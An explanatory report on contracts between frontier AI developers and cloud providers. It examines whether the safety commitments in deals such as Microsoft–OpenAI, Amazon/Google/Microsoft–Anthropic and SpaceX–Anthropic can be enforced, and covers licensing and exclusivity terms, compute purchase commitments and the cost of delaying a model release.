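# Partnerships between frontier AI developers and cloud providers: how safety commitments are structured and whether they can be enforced

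## What these agreements contain and how a safety commitment can be tested

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). The two groups have signed partnership agreements since 2019. Typically the cloud provider invests in the developer, supplies it with compute (chips and the data-centre capacity to run them) and sells its models to business customers. The developer promises to buy cloud services and gives its partner a financial stake in its success. The partners often say that they share a commitment to safety. Most of the contracts are secret, so it is hard to know whether such a commitment is a contractual duty between the companies or only a public statement.

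In a three-sentence joint statement in September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had signed a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" for the next phase of their partnership, that they were still working on a definitive agreement, and that their work was "grounded in our shared commitment to safety". A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to agree. By calling theirs non-binding, the companies made clear that neither could sue the other for departing from it. The phrase about safety had even less legal weight, because the companies used it to describe their partnership, not as a term of the memorandum. The definitive agreement might still have contained detailed safety duties, but readers could not tell from the statement.

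### What each side gives

Developers sign these agreements mainly to get compute. Training a model takes many specialised chips, and the finished model needs chips to answer each request. The best inside view of this dependence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The report draws on the companies' internal documents, including one in which a cloud provider wrote that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the computing resources available for training. It also cites a public April 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

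Customer demand can also exceed a developer's plans. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company ran short of compute and had to limit customers' usage. It then rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had bought the rival AI developer xAI.

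The cloud providers had several motives, some of which fit poorly with partnership. In documents that FTC staff reviewed, one provider called its agreement a "bridge" until its own models could compete. One listed the chance of a large cloud-spending commitment as its first reason. Another valued the "multi-year crystal ball" that a developer's plans gave it when deciding what data centres and chips to build. One provider saw little downside, because it could use the hardware itself or rent it to someone else if the developer ran out of money. All three large providers also build their own AI models, and one recorded that its partner saw it as a "competitive threat".

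Part of the invested money comes back to the investor because the developer spends it on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called circular spending. The purchase commitments have since grown far beyond the original investments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that these commitments require Anthropic to pay for its compute whatever happens, although its own customers can leave at any time.

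The roles overlap most visibly at Anthropic, which filed to list its shares in October 2026. Drawing on the filing and earlier coverage, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) found that each of the three companies is at once an investor, compute supplier, sales channel and competitor. Anthropic pays each of them a fee on the sales it makes through their clouds. Most of its non-voting Class N shares belong to what its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls "strategic business partners". The SpaceX agreement is a simpler rental of compute for a monthly payment.

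| Partnership | Began | What the cloud provider gives | What the developer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | July 2019 | Investment, compute, sales through Azure | Financial stake, cloud purchases, models for Microsoft's products |
| Google–Anthropic | 2023 | Investment, compute, sales through Vertex AI | Financial stake, cloud purchases, sales fees |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2023 | Investment, compute, sales through Bedrock | Financial stake, cloud purchases, sales fees, help with chip design |
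| Amazon–OpenAI | November 2025 | Compute (opening agreement) | Cloud purchases (opening agreement) |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | November 2025 | Investment, compute, sales through Azure | Financial stake, cloud purchases, sales fees |
| SpaceX–Anthropic | May 2026 | Compute | Monthly payments |

Bedrock and Vertex AI, in the table, are hosted model services, through which cloud providers offer access to AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. A hosted model service lets a business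 with an Amazon, Google or Microsoft account choose a model from a catalogue and send requests to the cloud provider. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, built a voice assistant on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. In this case, a rule against misuse could bind DoorDash, Amazon or Anthropic, and each sees a different part of the activity.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

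Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to provide documents and written answers for a study, without any particular law enforcement purpose. No journalist or researcher has had this power. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025. It covers the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships, which by the FTC's count had involved more than $20 billion of investment.

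The staff found that the cloud providers had obtained significant equity and some rights to revenue, and that the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The providers also had varying influence over their partners. At least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Several gave the provider access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code, in certain cases with the right to test or commercialise it. In at least one partnership, each company placed employees in the other's teams. One provider looked at its partner's revenue trends every week.

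Multiple partnerships restricted what the developer could offer to other cloud providers. In at least one, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own API, so it could not release a new model through the API before launching it on the partner's cloud.

The published text has no finding on safety. The staff did not report that either partner owed the other a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, hold back a release, apply safeguards or report an incident. The nearest passage concerns Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board, which Microsoft gave up in 2024. A company spokesperson told the press at the time that regular meetings would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". In a footnote, the staff also quoted a Microsoft web page that advertises "responsible AI content filtering", a product feature for customers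 using OpenAI models on Azure.

This absence is only weak evidence that the contracts lacked safety duties, though the study gives no evidence that they contained any. The FTC staff's first request covered every agreement between the partners, including side letters, so the FTC presumably received any safety clauses that existed in 2024. The second covered the launch and discontinuation of products and any rights of governance or oversight. But none of the five requests mentioned safety testing, safeguards or incidents, and the staff, who were studying competition, had no reason to pick such clauses out. Redactions also hide some details, such as what one partnership gave the cloud provider input on.

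Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, observed that some of these companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI. Holyoak suggested that it might be worth finding out whether contracts between such companies contain terms or "design requirements" that reshape consumer products. Holyoak's concern was free speech, particularly political censorship. But a clause that obliges a cloud provider to filter certain requests is a design requirement whatever its purpose, so an inquiry into censorship terms would also find safety terms.

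The study has other limits. The staff aggregated or anonymised what they published to protect trade secrets, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership and readers cannot tell which company is involved. The staff said their report was not a legal or economic analysis, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Holyoak, joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, dissented from the section on possible effects on competition. The confidential evidence stops in September 2024, before half of the partnerships in the table began.

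### Five questions to ask of a commitment

A reader can check a commitment for the parts that make it enforceable. If any is missing, the promise may still influence how people behave, but nobody can be sure of holding the company to it.

1. Who owes the duty? A named company has to do something or refrain from it.
2. To whom does it owe the duty? Somebody must be entitled to demand performance.
3. What triggers it? There has to be an event that both sides can recognise, such as a test result, a date or the release of a model.
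4. Who checks? Someone other than the company that owes the duty needs access to the facts.
5. What follows a breach? The answer may be a payment, the loss of a right, the end of the contract or a court order.

Ordinary commercial terms in this industry often do well on these questions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement with the chip company Broadcom that Anthropic filed with its registration statement. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. Anthropic covers the fee by issuing notes, a form of debt, at 9 per cent interest. The rate is 13 per cent for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The agreement therefore settles who owes the fee, to whom and when, and it sets the higher rate for a breach in advance. Broadcom can see for itself whether it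 has received what it is owed.

The release term in the FTC study also meets most of the criteria. The developer owes this duty to the cloud provider, the release of a new model triggers it, and the provider can check compliance by looking at what the developer sells to the public. The published account omits only the consequence of a breach.

The same questions have almost no answers in the September 2025 statement. It describes a commitment that "we" share, which means both companies hold it but neither owes it to anyone. The statement specifies no trigger, no consequence for a breach, and nobody to check compliance.

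The safety commitment in the SpaceX–Anthropic agreement, as Musk described it, is harder to test. After the companies announced the deal in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The parties are clear, and the consequence would be severe, since Anthropic would lose access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. But harm to humanity has no agreed measure, and the software developer Simon Willison presumed that Musk would be the judge, which would make the clause a new supply risk for Anthropic. Because the wording is vague, SpaceX might invoke the clause over conduct that most people would think harmless, or Anthropic might dispute its use in court over conduct that most people would think dangerous.

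It is also uncertain whether the clause exists. SpaceXAI's official announcement, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), contains no safety condition, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract has one.

### Why outsiders can neither enforce the contracts nor check them

Even if a partnership contract contains a precise safety clause, such as a duty on the developer to finish certain tests before release, a member of the public usually could not sue on the contract if the developer skipped the tests. Under American and English law, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The main exception covers people to whom the parties meant to give a right. For example, if one person pays another to deliver goods to a third, the third may be able to sue when the goods fail to arrive. Someone who would merely have been safer had the companies kept their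 word does not ordinarily qualify. Commercial contracts also often exclude this exception by stating that only the parties acquire any rights.

That leaves enforcement to the partner, which may be unwilling. The parties to a contract can generally agree to change a clause, and the party owed a duty can choose not to enforce it. A cloud provider that owns part of a developer and earns a fee on its sales would lose money by blocking a profitable release, whereas it has a financial interest in making the developer pay its bills. The provider might still enforce a safety term to protect its reputation and data centres, or to avoid legal claims if a model on its cloud does damage, but it would decide when to do so based on its own interests. Regulators, shareholders and injured customers may have claims under other laws, but those claims do not give them the partner's rights under the contract.

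Secrecy is a further obstacle, because outsiders cannot report a breach of a clause they have never seen. The law on share offerings makes only part of the contracts public. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including financing agreements with Amazon and Google, and redacted large parts of the commercial ones. US securities rules allow a company to omit information that is not material and that it treats as private or confidential. According to Rijo, the missing details include the revenue targets on which Google's funding depends and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's. The exhibits Rijo lists include no cloud-service contract, which is where one would expect to find rules on using the compute or protecting model weights.

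Even the length of a contract can be hard to establish. When SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms. Later that month SpaceX filed for its own share offering. The filing, quoted by Willison (2026), described payments running to May 2029 and a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that Musk then called the deal a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day cancellation right. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a research newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), added that SpaceX had cited the 90-day exit to justify not filing the agreements, whereas Anthropic's filing in October showed that no notice was possible before January 2027. The accounts may describe different agreements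 or later amendments, but outsiders cannot tell without the text.

The length of the lease also matters for Musk's supposed safety clause, because a company that can leave on 90 days' notice can withdraw its compute without proving harm. It could also do so because it wants the chips back, a possibility Musk mentioned too.

The available records deserve different degrees of trust. Contract text is the best evidence of a duty, even with passages missing. Sworn testimony is strong evidence because a witness who lies risks prosecution, but it covers only what the lawyers asked about. A company can be held liable for false statements in its securities filings, but these are written for investors, who usually want to know more about payment than about model testing. Press releases and executives' posts are good evidence of what a company wants people to believe. A newspaper report of a leaked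 contract may be accurate but omit the definition or exception that would decide a dispute.

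## Licences and sales rights: who may put the model on the market

A licence is permission to use technology that belongs to someone else. In a partnership between a developer and a cloud provider, the wording of the licence determines whether the developer alone decides when a model goes on sale. If the developer withholds a model because a safety test went badly, a cloud provider with its own licence and copy may still be free to release it.

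### What a licence can cover

The most important item is the model's weights. To run them, a company also needs the architecture (the design that determines how the weights combine to produce an output) and the inference code (the software that takes in a request and returns the model's answer). With all three and enough chips, a partner can offer the model to customers without using the developer's servers. Some safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse certain requests, would come with the model. Others, such as filters that block questions about making weapons, are separate programs that only apply if the partner running the model installs them.

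Fine-tuning code allows a partner to train the finished model further on its own examples. Businesses usually do this to make a model better at a particular job, but it can also weaken the model's training to refuse harmful requests, so the developer's safety tests may not apply to the version its partner sells. Rights to research methods go further, because a partner that knows how the developer selects data and runs its training can build a new model, which the developer has never tested and has no obvious right to keep off the market.

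A licence to finished products can be much narrower. A cloud provider might have the right to put a developer's chatbot into its office software while every request still goes to the developer's servers. The developer could then tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.

A partner can lawfully release a model against the developer's wishes only if it has both the weights and the right to deploy them. A cloud provider that runs a developer's service may have the weights in its data centres but no right to use them for anything else, and the developer could sue if the provider sold the model anyway. A right to deploy the model is of little use to a partner that has never received the weights.

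An exclusive licence adds a promise that the owner will not grant the same right to anyone else. If the two sides later make the licence non-exclusive, the partner keeps all its existing rights to the model, but the owner can grant the same rights to competitors.

### What Microsoft had obtained by October 2025

Microsoft and OpenAI made their first deal in 2019 and expanded it in 2023. By September 2025 Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In exchange, it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and built OpenAI's technology into Microsoft 365, its office software.

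The companies did not publish those contracts, but they later revealed some of the terms indirectly. When OpenAI (2025) announced a new definitive agreement on 28 October 2025, it listed several things each side "can now" do, which suggests the earlier contracts had restricted them. For instance, OpenAI can now develop products with other companies and sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft can now pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, without OpenAI.

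OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall after publication, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria, so the condition might be a safety rule to keep dangerous models from the public or, equally, a commercial rule to protect Microsoft from free versions of the models it sells.

Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's API. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to research, which OpenAI defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", would last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Research generally did not include the architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning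 code, and Microsoft kept its rights to these. It therefore had rights to everything it would need to run and modify OpenAI's models, and for some years to the methods for building new ones.

The announcement is least clear about a model that OpenAI has trained but decided not to release. OpenAI classed "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. The next sentence of the announcement excludes weights from research, apparently except for those internal models. A withheld model might therefore fall under the research rights, which expire earlier, but this depends on whether "intended" refers to OpenAI's plan when it trained the model or to its decision after testing it. Either way, Microsoft seems to have some right to the model for now, and OpenAI did not disclose whether that includes a right to sell it.

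The announcement uses the word "safety" once, in a condition that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails". The only published limit on what Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before AGI was a set of "compute thresholds" on attempts to develop AGI. OpenAI gave no figures, but wrote that the thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

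### Amazon's investment and the dispute over exclusivity

Exclusivity came under strain four months later, on 27 February 2026, when Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion lapses if the cloud partnership ends, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a report on the deal.

OpenAI (2026) announced that AWS would be the only outside cloud provider that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock and develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications.

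Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API came to depend on the difference between stateless and stateful services. A stateless API keeps nothing from earlier requests, so the customer's software has to send the model everything relevant each time. A stateful service keeps an agent's memory, its connections to other software and its users' permissions between requests. The published terms of October 2025 reserved OpenAI's API for Azure without making this distinction. On the day of the Amazon deal, however, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Azure was the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs. Azure would host any stateless request to an OpenAI model that resulted from the work with Amazon. It would also continue to host Frontier, although AWS could now distribute it. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) described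 the result as a "territorial split" between the two clouds.

In the joint statement, the companies said that the October terms had not changed, that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and that its share of OpenAI's revenue had always included sales through other clouds. But Windows Central cited a report that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon over Azure's exclusive rights. Microsoft did not sue, and instead renegotiated with OpenAI in April. Citing The Information, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributed the timing to OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS. It added that the chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, had reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

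Microsoft could enforce OpenAI's duty of exclusivity. A sale on another cloud would breach it, and Microsoft could learn of the sale from public announcements and sue. Even so, the two companies disagreed about what the duty covered, and Microsoft gave it up in a negotiation. If OpenAI owed Microsoft an equally precise safety duty, Microsoft could trade that away too, and outsiders might never hear of it.

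### The April 2026 terms

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same announcement of an amended agreement. Four of its five terms concern the licence, sales and payments, and the other states only that Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
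| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if sooner | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Share of its revenue from OpenAI models on Azure | None |

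None of the five terms concerns safety, and the word does not appear anywhere else in the announcement. The closest mention is of "applying AI to advance cybersecurity", which is a use for AI rather than a limit on it. In September 2025 the companies had described their work as grounded in a shared commitment to safety. They now described their way of working together instead as "grounded in flexibility, certainty", and a focus on spreading the benefits of AI. The contract may still contain safety duties, because an amendment usually leaves other terms in force.

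The Azure-first rule could still matter for safety, depending on how its exception is read. OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the capabilities they need. Taken literally, this requires that Microsoft be both unable and unwilling to support them. The exception would therefore not apply if Microsoft were technically able to host a new model but refused because it thought the model dangerous. OpenAI would then be unable to launch on another cloud first, and Microsoft would have something close to a veto. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", in which case OpenAI could take the model straight to Amazon. Foley's version makes better commercial sense, but only the contract could settle which reading is correct.

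Microsoft has a financial reason not to use such a veto. OpenAI pays it 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins*. These payments are reportedly capped at a total of $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Until the payments reach the cap, Microsoft gains from OpenAI's sales on rival clouds as well as on its own. After that, it would gain from sales on rival clouds only as a shareholder.

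Microsoft now has a stronger incentive to sell OpenAI's models on Azure. It used to pass 20 per cent of what it earned from those sales to OpenAI, The Decoder reported, but now keeps everything. Cutting off a suspicious Azure customer therefore costs Microsoft more than before. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), using Microsoft's quarterly filing, reported that the whole relationship with OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total.

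### Anthropic's sales through three clouds

Anthropic has no single outlet of this kind. In its registration statement, quoted by Rijo, the company wrote that it would "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider). On this description, a business that buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock becomes Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic pays Amazon a fee. A reseller would instead buy access from Anthropic and sell it under its own contract.

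Anthropic's accounts reflect the same arrangement. According to 龙 (Long) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus, Anthropic records the full price of these sales as revenue and the cloud provider's share as a marketing expense, on the grounds that it is the "principal" in the sale, the party that sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI had told investors and employees that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic answered that it was following established accounting rules. The accounting label does not determine who may cut off a customer, but a company that contracts directly with its customers can at least set its own conditions of use.

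It is less certain whether any of the three cloud providers also holds a licence to the technology behind Claude. The passages Rijo quotes describe only a sales channel, and Rijo's list of the filing's exhibits includes no model licence. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that all three providers also buy Claude for their own use or products, which they could do as ordinary customers.

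FTC staff found, however, that more than one of the three partnerships they studied gave the cloud provider access to core technology. Two of the three were Anthropic's, so Amazon or Google (or both) must have had some such access in 2024. The staff did not say which partnerships these were, or whether the access allowed a provider to deploy Claude without Anthropic's consent. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is publicly known, but any comparable licence to Claude would be in a contract that outsiders have not seen.

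Even so, Anthropic depends heavily on its sales partners. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Long cites Reuters' estimate that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees in 2025, or 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their clouds. At the end of that year, the two providers were collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate compute and how hard they promote Claude.

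### Whether more outlets make it easier to refuse

A developer that can sell through several outlets can turn down a partner that wants weaker safeguards or an earlier launch. OpenAI gained some of this freedom in April 2026, when it became able to offer its API on other clouds. But refusing a partner could be expensive. If a dispute ended OpenAI's cloud partnership with Amazon, OpenAI would lose whatever remained of the $35 billion. Anthropic would have to replace a large part of its revenue if it left one of its main clouds. OpenAI also cannot simply refuse Microsoft, whose licence runs through 2032.

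The end of exclusivity also makes it easier for a developer to bypass a cautious cloud provider. While Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's API, Microsoft could in principle have obstructed an API launch by declining to host it. If Foley's reading of the new exception is right, OpenAI would now respond to such a refusal by launching on Amazon instead. This may not be a great loss for safety, given how much Microsoft earns from OpenAI's releases, but it removes one of the few points at which a second company could have refused to support a launch and thereby obstructed it.

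Selling a model through more clouds also creates more work for the developer. If a model proves dangerous after release, OpenAI has to withdraw it from every cloud that offers it. OpenAI has to test the customised models for Amazon too, and an agent on AWS may keep its memory and permissions in a system that Amazon operates.

Competition over launch dates could make this harder. The FTC staff described a release term that bars a developer from offering a new model on its own API before the model is on the partner's cloud. If several clouds obtained this term, the developer would have to launch on all of them at once, and would face pressure to go ahead even if one provider's safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Azure-first rule reduces the rivalry between clouds for its models, because Amazon cannot normally expect to get a new one before Microsoft.

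Developers still compete with one another. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said that Microsoft can now choose among the best models, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". Microsoft also competes with developers. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that the company had frontier models of its own. A developer that could lose its place in a cloud provider's catalogue has a reason to release models early, whatever its contract says about safety.

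When a developer decides to withhold a model, the terms of the licence probably matter more than the number of outlets. Amazon's published rights are to distribute particular OpenAI services, whereas Microsoft has rights to the models themselves and might be able to keep offering a model that OpenAI had withdrawn everywhere else. That depends on whether Microsoft's right to sell a model begins when OpenAI finishes training it or only when OpenAI releases it, and on whether OpenAI can end that right by recalling the model. Neither company has published these details.

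## Compute supply: what purchase commitments do to the freedom to delay or refuse

A developer that holds back a model gives up the revenue it would have earned but still has to pay for its compute. How long the developer can afford to wait depends partly on the size of that bill and whether the developer can reduce it. Compute contracts might also let a cloud provider delay a release.

### How a compute commitment works

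Small cloud customers pay for the computing they use and can stop whenever they like. A frontier developer may need hundreds of thousands of chips, and a cloud provider may have to build data centres to supply them. The provider wants to know that the developer will pay before it builds, so the developer commits to minimum spending over several years and the provider reserves capacity in return.

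Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If a developer has promised to spend $10 billion in a year and uses only $7 billion worth of computing, it still owes $10 billion. This protects the provider whether the developer uses less because its customers leave or because it decides to take longer over safety tests.

Anthropic pays its three main clouds only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If a data centre opens late, the payments for it are therefore postponed.

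### Which contracts require payment for unused capacity

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's registration statement. Zinner reported from the filing that Anthropic promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. A failed safety test at Anthropic is not a breach by Google, so it would not release Anthropic from the minimum unless one of the exceptions covers it.

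| Agreement | Amount | Runs to | Payment for unused capacity | How the developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Yes | Serious breach by Google |
| Anthropic–Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Yes | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Anthropic–Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Yes | Serious breach by Microsoft; can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
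| Anthropic–SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Monthly fee | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| OpenAI–Microsoft | Additional $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The sums grew while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. An earlier draft of the prospectus put the Microsoft minimum at $31.4 billion and the SpaceX maximum at $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that by November, all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

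About $213.8 billion of that money may never be paid, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). It is in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier raising finance or obtaining permits. Anthropic would also keep most of the money it has committed to SpaceX if either company ended their agreements early.

OpenAI's obligations are harder to judge. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". It did not disclose how many years the purchases cover or whether it must pay for capacity it leaves idle. It submitted its own prospectus to regulators in June 2026, but confidentially (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*). It is also unclear whether OpenAI must pay for idle capacity under its contract with AWS.

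OpenAI's accounts can make the company look freer than it is, because a promise to buy cloud services in future years does not usually count as debt, even if the buyer cannot get out of it. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and spent only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. The $250 billion cloud commitment is about 19 times OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025.

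### Investment in stages, and money that returns to the investor

Google and Amazon are investing in Anthropic in stages. Zinner found that Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement, and that Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Before the filing appeared, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put the conditional part at $30 billion. Some of the money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses a target.

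Under these targets, Google could withhold its next payment without accusing Anthropic of a breach if Anthropic postponed a model and its revenue fell short as a result. Repeated delays might have this effect, but a single short delay probably would not, because the targets are measured over the preceding year and Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded them.

Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion that depend on compute capacity. Zinner says Anthropic must meet the capacity milestones, whereas Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes an Amazon credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers the compute. These accounts conflict if they concern the same money. Anthropic could withhold a finished model without missing a capacity milestone. But under Zinner's reading, it might lose the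 further investment if it decided to train smaller models and took less capacity.

The newer deals continue the circular spending that FTC staff described, in which a cloud provider's investment returns to it as cloud revenue. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, according to Nolan, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than eight times as much on Amazon's cloud. Most of that money will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, and Amazon has to pay for the data centres. The notes that cover Anthropic's rent to Broadcom are more directly circular, because Anthropic never receives the loan in cash. It can issue up to $42 billion of these notes, as Rijo reported.

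About 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites. Payments to Microsoft made up about half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion. Bishop found that Microsoft's $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

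A guaranteed minimum payment changes who loses money when a developer delays a model. If Anthropic paid Amazon only for what it used, Amazon would lose cloud revenue whenever Anthropic held back a popular model. Under a take-or-pay contract, Amazon still receives the minimum, so it has less reason to press for a launch. Amazon would lose some sales fees, and its shares in Anthropic might fall in value, but Anthropic would bear more of the cost.

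### What a three-month halt would cost

Suppose a developer finds a problem while safety-testing a finished model and postpones the release by three months. It keeps selling its older models. Assume it pays for its compute in equal instalments, the supplier has delivered all the capacity, and the developer cannot rent the chips to anyone else.

Under a contract for $100 billion over ten years, the developer pays $10 billion a year, so it owes $2.5 billion for the three-month halt. Under the terms that SpaceX published in June 2026, which charge $1.25 billion a month and require 90 days' notice to leave, it owes $3.75 billion. Giving notice on the first day of the halt would not reduce that amount, because the contract would still run until the halt ended. The developer would then lose the chips just as it was ready to launch.

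SpaceX and Anthropic have since enlarged their deal. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The table compares three months' payments under each contract with Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Contract | Owed over three months | As a share of Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
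|---|---|---|
| $100 billion over ten years | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| $1.25 billion a month | $3.75 billion | 22% |
| $3.1 billion a month | $9.3 billion | 55% |

The revenue at risk depends on what customers do. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If the new model would have brought a similar rise and the delay prevented all of it, the developer would lose $5.4 billion. If customers who account for a tenth of its revenue also left for a rival at the start of the halt, it would lose another $1.7 billion. It would lose the full $17.0 billion only if it also had to withdraw its existing models.

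Under a purchase commitment, the developer owes the compute payments whether it releases the model or not. In a purely financial comparison between launching now and launching later, the payments should therefore cancel out, leaving only the revenue lost by waiting. Without a commitment, the developer could offset part of that loss by renting fewer chips during the delay. A commitment removes this saving, and it can also leave the developer without enough cash to survive a delay that would have been worthwhile in the long run.

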